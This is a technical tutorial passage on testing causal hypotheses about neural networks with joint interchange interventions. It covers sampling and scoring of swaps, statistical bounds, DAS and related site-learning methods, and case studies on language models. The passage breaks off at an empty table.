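A poor choice of interventions can give a high score to a site that has no effect on the network's output. In hierarchical equality, flipping both Y1 and Y2 never changes the answer, so if we tested only those swaps, even such a site would score 100%.

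Choosing inputs at random helps, but not enough. A random pair of shapes is equal one time in three, so a variable changes value in 4/9 of swaps:

| Values that change | Share of random two-source swaps | Counterfactual label | Swap has no effect | Any swap flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31% | Same as base | Pass | Fail |
| One | 49% | Opposite of base | Fail | Pass |
| Both | 20% | Same as base | Pass | Fail |

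A swap with no effect passes 51% of these tests. Balancing the labels, as Geiger and colleagues did in their 2023 experiments, prevents a network from scoring well by always answering True, but it can still score well by repeating its answer to the base input. To prevent that, we also need to check how often the label differs from the base input's answer.

A stricter filter keeps only tests whose label differs from the base's answer *and* from each source's answer, as in the first single-source example. With two sources, such a test looks like this:

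| Input | Y1 | Y2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) | True | False | False |
| Source for Y1: (square, square, pentagon, triangle) | True | False | False |
| Source for Y2: (triangle, pentagon, square, square) | False | True | False |
| Joint swap | True | True | True |

We can find such tests without running the network. We draw a base and two sources, run the algorithm on all three, compute the label, and discard the combination if the label matches any of the three answers. In this task, we keep about one in ten random combinations.

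When there are only two possible answers, the filter leaves only cases where the label is the opposite of the base's answer, so a network that flips its answer whenever anything disturbs it would score 100%. We therefore also need swaps that replace the states but keep the values, for which the answer should stay the same.

Second, the filter removes every swap that flips both Y1 and Y2. To test these double swaps, we can also run each single swap on the same base and sources, and count a success only if all three results are right. The answer should flip after either single swap and match the original after the double swap. A network whose answer never changes fails this test, and one that answers at random passes an eighth of the time.

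Even this can't detect every fallback. A network might return to the base's answer when both sites disagree with the leftover state, like the earlier AND network with a leftover copy. For hierarchical equality that answer is always correct, so we could detect the fallback only from the output scores.

These difficulties mostly disappear when the task has many possible answers. Researchers can also create more answers, as in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), where the source prompt uses default answer words such as "true" and "false" and the base prompt can use others such as "dog" and "cat". The label is the source's conclusion expressed in the base's words. The researchers choose pairs whose label also differs from the base's original answer, so a successful swap changes "dog" to "cat".

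Another method is to choose the label first and then build the inputs. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studies networks that memorize a sequence and repeat it. The researchers choose the sequence that the network should produce after the swap, such as "b d a c", and then pick some positions at random, such as the first and third. The base is this target sequence with random tokens at those positions, and the source is the target with random tokens at all the others. Neither contains the whole target, except by chance, so the network has to combine the two to produce it.

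### Sampling by stratum

That experiment selects each position with probability one half, which makes every subset of positions equally likely but not every subset size. With ten positions, 66% of swaps would overwrite four, five or six of them, and only 1% would overwrite exactly one. To compare single and joint swaps, it is better to choose the number of positions first and then choose which ones.

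Random inputs also cover the combinations of values unevenly. In hierarchical equality, a two-source swap involves four True/False values, two in the base and two from the sources. On average, random inputs make all four True in 1 of 81 tests and all four False in 16 of 81. Out of 19,200 random tests, we would expect about 237 with all four True and 3,800 with all four False. If we choose the values first and then draw random inputs that produce them, we can run 1,200 tests for each of the 16 combinations.

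In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) measure error by drawing a high-level intervention first and then a low-level one that realizes it. In a network, the low-level state should still come from a real input.

At a minimum, I would report the results separately by:

- how many variables the swap overwrites
- how many of them change value
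- which combination of values results

Suppose a network passes every two-source swap in which at most one value changes, but only half of those in which both change. Its IIA is 90% on random inputs and 87.5% if all 16 cases have equal weight. Reporting the separate scores of 100% and 50% shows where the errors are and lets readers calculate the IIA under a different weighting. The 2023 experiments on hierarchical equality also call for caution because they randomly mixed one-variable and two-variable swaps. If half of such a mix is two-variable swaps and only these fail, an overall IIA of 95% means 90% on the two-variable swaps.

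The choice can matter much more than this. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a small digit-recognition network and compared the reduced network with the original under matching swaps. The best reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, including mild and severe ones.

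We also need to test what the hypothesis leaves out. Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known explanations, some of which they had deliberately broken. Only causal measures reliably detected the broken ones, and only if they included interventions on variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant. For a swap test, this means replacing the supposedly irrelevant parts of the leftover state with those from other inputs, as causal scrubbing does, and checking that the label still holds.

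### Covering pairs and triples of values

With ten variables we can't repeat every combination of base and source values many times. Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they often deal with it by covering every combination of a few settings at a time. For ten True/False variables, there are 45 pairs of variables and four combinations of values for each, or 180 in all. Six tests can cover them:

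1. In one test, make every variable False.
2. In the other five, make each variable True in exactly three tests, choosing a different three for each variable. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, which is just enough.

Any two variables are both False in the first test. Each is True in three of the other five tests, so both must be True together in at least one. Because the two variables have different sets of three, each is also True in some test where the other is False.

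A table of tests like this is called a covering array. According to the US standards agency NIST, if every failure involves at most t factors, testing all combinations of t values is in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing. For software, t can seemingly be small. NIST reports that one or two factors cause most failures, and that in several studies, testing all combinations of four to six values found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

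Nobody has shown that neural networks follow this rule, and there is some reason to doubt it. For example, if nine identical components determine an output by majority vote and all nine start in agreement, an experimenter has to change five of them to change the output. Covering pairs and triples is a good minimum, but passing those tests doesn't rule out failures that involve more variables.

For swaps, we need to cover more than each variable's final value. A variable can be True or False in the base, and we can leave it alone, set it to True or set it to False, which makes six options per variable. With ten variables, there are 25,920 ways to choose three variables and an option for each, assuming suitable inputs exist for all of them. If all options are equally likely, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly include every combination. Covering arrays are therefore most useful when each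 run takes a lot of compute or some values are rare.

If the tests already exist, we can measure which combinations of options they cover. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues propose this in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* for cases where covering arrays are impractical. A study that ran thousands of random swaps could report, for example, that they included every pair of options but only 80% of the triples.

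### How many tests are enough

If we draw N swaps independently and the network passes a proportion p of them, the standard error of the IIA is √(p(1 − p)/N). In 2023, Geiger and colleagues used 19,200 test examples for hierarchical equality, which gives a standard error of 0.36 percentage points for an IIA of 50%, 0.22 for 90% and 0.07 for 99%. Sampling error is rarely a problem for the overall score at that size, but a case with only 237 tests has a standard error of about 2 points at an IIA of 90%.

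The formula gives a standard error of zero if the network passes every test, which is too optimistic. The "rule of three" from medical statistics is more useful in that case. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in N tests is (1 − f)^N. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/N, so 3/N is an approximate upper limit on f with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no events doesn't mean none can occur.

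With 19,200 passes and no failures, the limit is 0.016%, which would still allow about 83 failures among the 531,441 two-source swaps. For a case with 237 tests, the limit is 1.3%. These limits apply only to the distribution we sampled from, so a failure that random inputs almost never trigger could still happen every time on deliberately chosen inputs.

Méloux and colleagues found that their measure could stabilize with as few as 30 sampled interventions. That may be enough to detect a badly wrong explanation, but an explanation that fails on nearly 10% of interventions could still pass all 30 tests.

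Three common practices make these figures too optimistic:

- **Reusing inputs.** Pairing 100 inputs in every possible way gives 10,000 swaps, but they are not 10,000 independent tests. If a few of the inputs are unusual, they affect hundreds of swaps each. To estimate the uncertainty about new inputs, we should resample whole inputs, not individual swaps.
- **Stopping when the result looks good.** An ordinary confidence interval assumes that we fixed N in advance. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often we check them. The simplest kind is wide, but a kind that adapts to the variation in the results needs far fewer tests. For the reduced network that scored 99.0%, it took 64 tests instead of 1,141 to establish an agreement of at least 90%.
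- **Reporting the best of many alignments.** If we try 100 alignments and keep the best, its score is probably partly luck. We can test the winner on new swaps, or divide the permitted error probability by 100.

### Searching for failures

Random tests spend most of their time on cases that the network handles well. We can instead look at the failures we have found and run more tests like them. The average over these tests then no longer estimates the original IIA, because we have deliberately chosen difficult cases. Asiaee corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

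weight = probability under the original distribution / probability under the distribution actually used

If we test a kind of swap twice as often as the original distribution would, we give each of its results half the weight. We still draw a fixed share of the tests from the original distribution to prevent very large weights. If that share is 70%, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

A sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more tests than plain random sampling in both comparisons. It needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88, to show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, and 3,800, compared with 1,217, to show that a good one scored at least 90%. Targeted sampling is probably more useful for finding examples of rare failures, which neither comparison measured.

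Failed interventions can show what is missing from the hypothesis. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute (A and B) or C from three True/False conditions. They found a site that seemed to hold the final answer, but its IIA was only about 78%. They then drew a graph connecting two inputs if swaps between them worked in both directions, and found two groups in which nearly all inputs were connected. "A and B" was False throughout one group and True throughout the other, and swaps between the groups worked poorly. This suggested adding "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable. An experimenter can use such a variable to define new strata even before revising the algorithm.

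A more systematic search compares several hypotheses and runs only the interventions on which they disagree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, do this in a loop:

1. List the candidate algorithms that fit the ordinary data.
2. Find an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results.
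3. Run it on the network and discard every candidate that predicted wrongly.
4. Stop when the remaining candidates agree on all interventions up to a chosen size.

If the true algorithm was on the list, every remaining candidate now correctly predicts all interventions up to that size, including those nobody ran. The loop can be short because one result may eliminate many candidates. With True/False results, telling 16 candidates apart takes at least four interventions in the worst case.

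Step 2 can be hard. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sufficiently small distinguishing intervention exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But if we limit the number of variables an intervention can change, we can check all the possibilities.

The loop was tested on networks that read images of three coloured digits, in which the ink colour indicated how large the digit was. Networks that used shape and networks that used colour gave the same answers on ordinary images. The loop needed on average 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was using, and its conclusions were correct whenever the true algorithm was among the candidates.

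The loop could end with a false guarantee when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Since all the candidates made the same mistake, the search did not test for it. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore added twenty random interventions at the end, which exposed 69% of the false guarantees. Twenty is a small number for this purpose, because there is a 36% chance that all twenty would miss a failure that affects 5% of interventions.

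## Learning the sites from multi-source examples

When a swap doesn't produce the counterfactual label, either the hypothesis is wrong or the experimenter chose the wrong sites. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these failures as training data and adjusts the sites until the swaps produce the counterfactual labels.

Joint swaps can lead this kind of search to better sites. In the earlier AND network with a leftover copy, sites A and B pass every single-source swap, so a search that used only those swaps could stop there, even though joint swaps would still produce errors. We can remove these errors by splitting C in two and adding each half to the site whose input it copies. A swap then changes a value and its copy together, so A and B always match their copies and the network always outputs A AND B. The network therefore implements the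 algorithm on these larger sites, rather than on A and B alone.

### How the search works

The experimenter chooses a layer and a size for each variable's subspace. DAS then learns the rotation R from the subspace formula given earlier, by minimizing this sum over many choices of a base b and sources s₁ to sₖ:

Σ Loss(network's output on b with subspaces 1 to k taken from s₁ to sₖ, counterfactual label)

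The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the label a high probability. The steps are:

1. Train the network on the task as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Generate examples. Each has a base, one or more sources, a list of the variables to overwrite, and the label that the algorithm gives.
3. Run the network on these inputs, swap the subspaces under the current rotation, and compute the loss.
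4. Use gradient descent to adjust R, keeping it a rotation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then measure the IIA.

The two-unit AND network shows why the search minimizes a loss instead of maximizing IIA directly. Using the raw units as sites amounts to a rotation of 0 degrees, while the rotation of −20 degrees separates the two inputs exactly. At 0 degrees, one of the 16 pairs of sources fails because the output is −0.26 when it should be positive. At −10 degrees the same pair still fails, so the IIA is still 93.75%, but the output has risen to −0.06. The loss on that swap is therefore lower, so the search can move in the right direction before the IIA improves.

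The swap starts to pass at about −14 degrees, and the IIA stays at 100% from there to about −23 degrees. Many rotations therefore get a perfect score, even in this tiny network.

### Hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random list of four numbers, and the network was always right, even on objects it had never seen. They generated 640,000 examples to train each rotation and 19,200 to test it. Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* is a hands-on version of the experiment in pyvene.

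The experiment compared the usual algorithm, which computes both equality relations, with one that computes only the left relation as an intermediate variable and leaves the rest to the final step. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each. Chance is 50%, and "size" is the number of dimensions per variable.

| Hidden units | Size | Both relations: layers 1, 2, 3 | Left relation only: layers 1, 2, 3 |
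|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 88%, 51%, 50% | 85%, 54%, 50% |
| 16 | 2 | 97%, 54%, 50% | 85%, 55%, 50% |
| 16 | 8 | 100%, 57%, 50% | 90%, 56%, 50% |
| 32 | 16 | 99%, 67%, 53% | 99%, 65%, 50% |

Sites made of whole neurons did much worse. For both relations in layer 1, a brute-force search over groups of adjacent neurons reached 60%. Rounding the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of whole neurons reached 73%, presumably because it can combine non-adjacent neurons.

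The drop by layer 3 suggests that the network has already combined the two relations into an answer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found the same drop on held-out examples when they used rotations. The drop disappeared with more flexible, non-linear maps, though such maps also score over 80% on untrained networks. Low scores in layer 3 therefore show that a rotation can't separate the variables there, but the information may still be present.

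In layer 1, the algorithm with both relations scores 100% and the left-only algorithm scores 90% because the search for the left relation missed a better alignment. The left-only algorithm is a weaker hypothesis about the same network, so if a rotation passes practically all swaps on both relations, its left subspace should also pass nearly all swaps on the left relation alone. An alignment scoring close to 100% therefore existed. This means the gap isn't evidence for the algorithm with both relations, and a low DAS score in general may mean only that gradient descent failed to find a better alignment.

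Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the left-relation subspace encodes the relation itself or the two objects, for later comparison. They trained a second rotation inside that subspace to find the identity of the first object, and its IIA never rose above 51%. The network seems to store whether the objects are equal without storing which objects they are.

### A language task in BERT

The second experiment used the same task as the 2020 study of BERT, in which two sentences differ by one word. The algorithm in that study had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words. The new algorithm adds a second, which records whether the sentences contain a negation.

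DAS searched the state at BERT's start-of-input marker because BERT's final answer comes from that position. With 256 dimensions per variable, the IIA was 100% in layer 9, compared with 67% in layer 7 and 86% in layer 11. With 64 dimensions, it was still 96% in layer 9. Rounding the learned rotation to whole neurons gave an IIA of only 51%.

However, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first sentence's word also scored 96% in layer 9, only slightly below the winning hypothesis. The decomposition test also gave a different result here. A second rotation inside the subspace for the relation between the words found the words with an IIA of up to 98%. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the subspace is a "data structure" holding two words, so the perfect score for the relation didn't show that BERT had computed it by that layer.

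### Scores on training data, and random networks

In both sets of results, each IIA is the best of three runs and was measured on the examples used to train the rotation. The risk of overfitting depends on how many numbers the search can adjust relative to the number of examples. It is negligible for hierarchical equality, where splitting 16 dimensions into two perpendicular subspaces of 8 takes 8 × 8 = 64 numbers and there were 640,000 examples. It is serious for BERT, because splitting 768 dimensions into three parts of 256 takes 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 numbers and there were only 24,000 training examples. Geiger and colleagues generated 1,920 test examples for the BERT experiment, and the scores on those would be more informative.

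A search can also succeed because a layer is so large that some direction in it happens to have the right effect. To check this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which answer the hierarchical equality task correctly half the time. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

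An untrained copy of the network is a good control for any learned site. Unlike a randomly chosen subspace, it shows what the search can achieve when there is nothing to find. This control matters most in language models, whose layers have thousands of dimensions.

### One score for two kinds of swap

For the algorithms with two variables, Geiger and colleagues randomly chose whether each example would swap one variable or both. They reported a single score for the mix, which can hide failures on double swaps. The AND network with a leftover copy passes all single swaps and 87.5% of double swaps, so it would score 93.75% in an even mix. The network consistently fails one kind of double swap, but a reader who saw only that score would probably think the alignment was slightly imprecise.

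If we know the overall score and the share of double swaps, we can calculate how low the score on double swaps could be:

lowest possible IIA on double swaps = 1 − (1 − overall IIA) / share of double swaps

In the hierarchical equality experiment, subspaces of size 2 in a layer of 16 units scored 97%. The score on double swaps alone could have been as low as 94% if they made up half of the examples, or 91% if they made up a third.

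The 100% result for subspaces of size 8 doesn't have this problem. Two such subspaces fill the 16-unit layer, so double swaps are redundant, as in the hand-built network. In BERT, the two subspaces take up 512 of the 768 dimensions at one position, and every other position keeps its base state, so double swaps test something that single swaps don't. Few failures could go undetected with the 100% result in layer 9, but many could with the 96% result for smaller subspaces.

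Experimenters know which examples are double swaps, so they can report single-swap and double-swap scores separately without running anything new. The training set should still include both kinds, because training only on single swaps does not penalize sites that fail when swapped together.

### Learning the sizes as well

DAS requires the experimenter to choose the subspace sizes. Finding the best size for one variable in a layer of 1,024 dimensions could take 1,024 separate searches, and with several variables the experimenter has to consider combinations of sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns the sizes.

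After the rotation, the coordinates form a numbered list, and each variable gets a stretch of the list between two boundaries. The boundaries have to be adjustable by gradient descent, so at first they are blurred. Coordinate i takes this share of its value from source j:

Mⱼ(i) = sigmoid((i − bⱼ) / β) × sigmoid((bⱼ₊₁ − i) / β)

The rest comes from the base or the other sources. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁ are the boundaries, and β controls how blurred they are. If the boundaries are 2.5 and 5.5 and β is 1, coordinate 4 takes 67% of its value from the source, and coordinate 6, just outside, takes 37%. When β has fallen to 0.1, coordinate 4 takes almost exactly 100% and coordinate 6 takes 0.7%. Training gradually lowers β, and for the final test every share becomes 0 or 1, which makes the operation an ordinary subspace swap.

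Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. One hypothesis was that Alpaca checks the amount against the lower price and the upper price, and says yes if both checks succeed. This hypothesis and a simpler one with only the lower check both had an IIA that matched or exceeded the 85%. Two other hypotheses, one based on the midpoint between the prices and one that treated the price range as a single variable, peaked at about 72%. With a random rotation, the first two hypotheses would score about 50% and the other two about 60%.

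The objective allows any number of sources, but this experiment used one source per swap and gave both variables subspaces of the same size. The experiment supports each check separately but doesn't show that Alpaca combines the two sites as the algorithm does. A joint test could start from an amount within the range, then take the lower check from a run with an amount that is too low and the upper check from a run with one that is too high. The label would be "no", but if Alpaca kept the base run's answer when both sites conflicted with it, as the AND network does, it would still output "yes". Trinley and colleagues also used this method to learn their subspace sizes in their study of pronouns.

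### Training the network to pass

Interchange intervention training (IIT), from the 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues, uses almost the same loss as DAS but changes the network's weights instead of a rotation. The experimenter decides in advance which neurons should hold each variable, and training makes swaps of those neurons' values produce the outputs the causal model predicts. The layers before a site help compute its state in both the base run and the source run, so each training step adjusts their weights for both runs.

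One test used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. During training, certain digits never appeared in certain positions. On images with those combinations, an ordinarily trained network got 0% right, with an IIA of 20.6%, while an IIT network got 93.9% right, with an IIA of 94.9%. The IIT network's accuracy fell to 0.09% without additional swaps that pasted the state for one position into another. These swaps probably help because they can create the combinations missing from the training images.

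Simply cutting and pasting parts of the images did nearly as well on this task, at 90.9%. But on a language task, the equivalent change to the training sentences led to perfect accuracy but very low IIA. Ordinary accuracy can therefore improve even if the network doesn't implement the intended algorithm.

If the loss is zero, the network implements the algorithm it was trained on. But the loss, like the paper's definition of IIA, covers only swaps of one variable at a time, so this guarantee doesn't extend to joint swaps.

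IIT also never swaps the parts of a network that the alignment leaves out, so those parts can still influence the output, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Their stricter version swaps these parts too and penalizes the network if the output changes. They used it to build 86 small transformers that implement known algorithms, on which researchers can test interpretability methods. Swapping supposedly irrelevant parts often had large effects in networks trained with plain IIT, but much smaller effects in networks trained with the stricter version.

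The added loss is computed by swapping one leftover part at a time. If two leftover parts each held enough information to preserve an answer, swapping either one alone would not change the answer, and the penalty would miss both. Training would have to swap groups of leftover parts together to detect them.

### Locating several variables in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly try to make the search faster or more automatic. They often look for several variables, but they test them one at a time:

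- *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to choose which word's state to swap, a choice that earlier methods left to the experimenter. Its benchmark, RAVEL, contains named entities with several attributes each, and a good swap changes one attribute without disturbing the others. This checks that the attributes are separate, but not that two swaps work together.
- *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes DAS as dividing a state into one subspace per variable, and then swaps a single variable's value.
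- Li and colleagues used DAS to find the sites in their study of GPT-2 small, with a one-dimensional subspace for each True/False variable.

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, match all the variables to sites at the same time, and need no gradient descent to do it:

1. Swap each variable in the algorithm on a fixed list of base and source pairs, and record how the output changes. Do the same for every candidate site in the network.
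2. Compare these records. If swapping a neuron changes the output on the same pairs as swapping Y1, the neuron is a good match for Y1.
3. Use optimal transport, a method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost, to spread each variable's weight over the sites that resemble it.
4. For each variable, keep the best few sites and choose how strongly to change them, using a separate set of pairs.
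5. Measure the IIA on new pairs.

In larger networks, PLOT can first pick a layer and then either search inside it or leave that search to DAS. The table shows average IIA and running time. For the last two tasks, "PLOT alone" is the version that first picks a layer or time step and then searches its principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most.

| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS everywhere |
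|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 99.3%, 4 seconds | – | 99.7%, 184 seconds |
| Adding two 4-bit numbers | 93.6%, 20 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds | 99.1%, 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice (Gemma-2-2B) | 86.1%, 68 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes | 89.6%, 510 minutes |

The averages don't show how much the results on the multiple-choice task depended on the variable. PLOT alone did better than DAS on the variable for the answer's letter (95.8% against 87.0%) but much worse on the variable for the answer's position in the list (76.4% against 92.2%).

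PLOT's final intervention gives each selected site a weight and multiplies all the weights by a common strength, so it isn't always a pure swap. In one run on hierarchical equality, it selected six neurons and a strength of 6, which would be a full swap if the weights were equal. Because they were unequal, some neurons moved past their source values and others fell short, which can create a combination of values that no input produces.

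Earlier studies, including the 2023 DAS paper, computed a single score over swaps that change a variable's value and swaps that leave it the same. Chang and colleagues object that a site with no effect passes every swap of the second kind, so they test the two kinds separately and give them equal weight. On hierarchical equality, PLOT scored at least 99% on both kinds for each variable.

They don't report joint swaps, though. PLOT matches the variables together, but it adjusts and tests each variable's sites separately, with one source, so the sites may overlap. In one multiple-choice run, PLOT used parts of layers 20 and 21 for both variables. The DAS comparison has the same problem because it trains a separate rotation for each variable. In one hierarchical equality run, it found ten dimensions for one relation and four for the other in the same 16-unit layer, and nothing in the search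 required the two sets to be perpendicular. To swap both variables, an experimenter would first have to check for overlap or train a single rotation on two-source examples.

The addition task would suit a joint test. Its variables are the carries, each of which helps determine the next. We could change the first carry and hold the second at its base value. According to the algorithm, only the second-lowest digit of the sum should then change. If a higher digit also changed, the first carry would be affecting it through a route that bypasses the site for the second.

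## What joint swaps have found in language models

The clearest joint swap on a pretrained language model comes from Juan and colleagues, who changed two parts of a stored number using two different sources. Gemma4-12B-it writes a number one digit at a time, and its output layer scores each digit by how far the final state points in that digit's direction. Telling ten digits apart takes nine directions, so they rotated their 22-dimensional subspace of the state at the last prompt token, after layer 43 of 48, to separate out nine dimensions, called D. These contain everything in the subspace that the output layer could use to choose between digits, while the other 13, called L, contain none of it.

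The hypothesis is that D sets the next digit the model writes, while L holds the whole number and sets the digit after that.

L looks almost irrelevant when it is swapped alone. When the source's first digit differed from the base's, swapping L alone gave the new digit a probability of 14.0%, compared with 94.7% for swapping D alone. Swapping L alone produced the source's complete answer in 3.2% to 6.4% of cases.

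In the first joint test, the answers to the two source problems share their first digit. For example, the base is 17 + 14, D comes from a problem whose answer is 52, and L comes from one whose answer is 57. The model gave the L source's answer (57 in the example) in 69.2% of cases and the D source's answer (52) in 3.7%. When D and L both came from the D source, the model gave that source's answer in 79.9% of cases. L therefore strongly affects the answer when D has also changed.

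However, 57 is also the second source's own answer. A stricter test uses sources that differ in both digits, such as 52 for D and 67 for L. The label is then 57, which is not the answer to any of the three problems. The table uses these numbers to stand for all the examples:

| Swap | 52 (first source) | 57 (label for the mixed swap) | 31 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and L both from the first source | 74.5% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
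| D from the first source, L from the second | 4.7% | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| D only | 10.4% | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| L only | 4.4% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| D from the first source, L from an unrelated number | 8.7% | 49.1% | 10.9% |

In the last row, the middle column counts answers that end in the unrelated number's units digit. The score there is nearly as high as the mixed swap's. This supports the hypothesis and is not a failed control, because the units digit follows whatever number L carries.

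In the mixed swaps, the tens digit followed D in 83.9% of cases and the units digit followed L in 57.7%. When a single source supplied both parts, the figures were 88.3% and 77.9%. Combining two sources therefore lowered the rate by about 4 points for the tens digit and about 20 points for the units digit.

### What the L-only row adds

The simplest algorithm takes the tens digit from D and the units digit from L. If we swap only L, the algorithm predicts the base's tens digit followed by the source's units digit. For example, a base with tens digit 3 and a source of 67 should give 37. But the model kept its original answer in 75.9% of these swaps. The algorithm therefore does worse on single swaps of L than on joint swaps, whereas the AND network with a leftover copy showed the opposite pattern.

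The leftover state might explain this. The prompt still contains "17 + 14", so once the model has written "3", it may be able to work out the "1" again without using L. If D has made it write "5", the prompt no longer determines a sensible next digit, and L has more influence. Juan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The D-only row could help test it. The algorithm predicts 51 there, with the tens digit from the source and the units digit from the base, but the table has no column for that answer. About 65% of the outputs fall outside all three columns, and it would be useful to know how many of them match the algorithm's prediction.

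Juan and colleagues also measured the effect of L on the next digit. They made the mixed swap with sources that share a first digit, supplied that digit as the next token, and let the model continue without further changes. The second source's units digit was the model's top choice in 77.6% of cases. Its average probability was 73.7%, compared with 1.0% when both parts came from the first source.

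At this second step, the difference between the two runs barely resembled a normal change of digit at layer 44 (cosine similarity 0.11) but closely resembled one at layer 45 (0.72). This timing fits the explanation that later layers read L by attending back to the altered position, since layers up to 43 had already processed that position before the swap.

A second model, Ministral-3-14B, also showed a delayed effect. But swapping its whole subspace produced the right complete answer only 30% to 40% of the time, so much of what determines its answers lies outside that subspace.

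### Matching entities to attributes

Researchers have also used joint swaps to study how a model keeps track of which facts belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model must connect Bob with Thailand rather than France. They hypothesize that the model attaches a label, or binding ID, to each person and each country, then retrieves the country whose ID matches the person's.

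Feng and Steinhardt intervened on the states at the names and countries, across all layers of LLaMA-30b. In one experiment, they copied a country's state from another prompt, and the model connected the new country with the original person. When they copied both a person and a country from the same source prompt, the model connected those two. The single swap is more informative because it combines a person from the base prompt with a country from the source, so it shows that the two need not have appeared in the same prompt for the model to connect them.

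The second experiment changes the IDs but leaves the people and countries unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second ID by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the IDs of the two people, the two countries, or both. Here they measured accuracy against the original pairs.

| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
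|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The scoring compares only the two countries in the prompt, so a score near 0% means that the model consistently chose the wrong one. Exchanging either set of IDs alone shows that the IDs matter, but a model that chose the other country whenever any ID changed would give the same results. Exchanging both sets rules that out because it restores the original answers, as expected if the model compares the IDs. The single exchanges show that the original answers don't return simply because the edits have no effect. Random changes of the same size left accuracy at 97% or above.

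The change here is an average over many runs and not a state from one source, so strictly speaking this isn't an interchange intervention, and it could produce states that no prompt would. An advantage of averages is that they can come from a different task. With three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones estimated from prompts that listed all the people before any of the countries. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 88% for IDs estimated from the original kind of prompt and 31% for random ones.

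### Changing one copy and holding the other

In the binding experiment, the two IDs are at different words, so an experimenter can change either one. If both are copies of the same earlier value, changing that value changes both, and the answer stays the same. A joint swap can change the earlier value while holding one copy fixed, so that only the other copy changes.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used joint swaps on stories about what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what Carla believes the cup contains.

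According to their hypothesis, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers in four steps:

1. It marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story.
2. It stores a copy of the character's and object's marks at the drink that goes with them. This copy is the address.
3. It brings another copy of the marks for "Carla" and "cup" to the end of the question. This copy is the pointer.
4. It finds the drink whose address matches the pointer.

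The test copies the states of the character and object words from a source story into the base. The source story asks the same question but mentions Carla and the cup first and uses different drinks. Copying these states changes Carla and the cup from second to first.

If the experimenter changes nothing else, the model recomputes both the address and the pointer. The coffee's address and the pointer now both encode "first", so the answer should still be "coffee". A swap at words that play no role would give the same result.

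The joint version also resets the states at the two drinks to their base values. The coffee's address stays "second" while the pointer becomes "first", which matches the beer's address. The expected answer is therefore "beer", which is neither the base's answer nor the source's. The model gave this answer when Prakash and colleagues made the swap at layers 20 to 34. When they did not reset the drinks' states, accuracy measured against "beer" was low, as the hypothesis predicts.

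Holding states at their base values makes the base the second source, as in the first step of path patching. Prakash and colleagues extended this to separate the character's mark from the object's. In one version, they changed the marks of both the characters and the objects but kept the drinks and the mark of the character in the question fixed. They predicted that the answer would change from "unknown" to a particular drink.

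Another experiment replaced both drinks' states together, using a source that tells the same story with its two sentences in the opposite order. At layers 33 to 38, the model's answer changed to the other drink. The swap has to be joint because copying only one drink's state would leave two drinks with the same marks, and the hypothesized algorithm doesn't determine which to choose in that case.

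#### A gap between two single swaps

Some stories include a sentence about whether one character can see the other's actions. Prakash and colleagues copied states from a story in which the character could see and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink.

| Sites overwritten | Layers where the swap worked |
|---|---|
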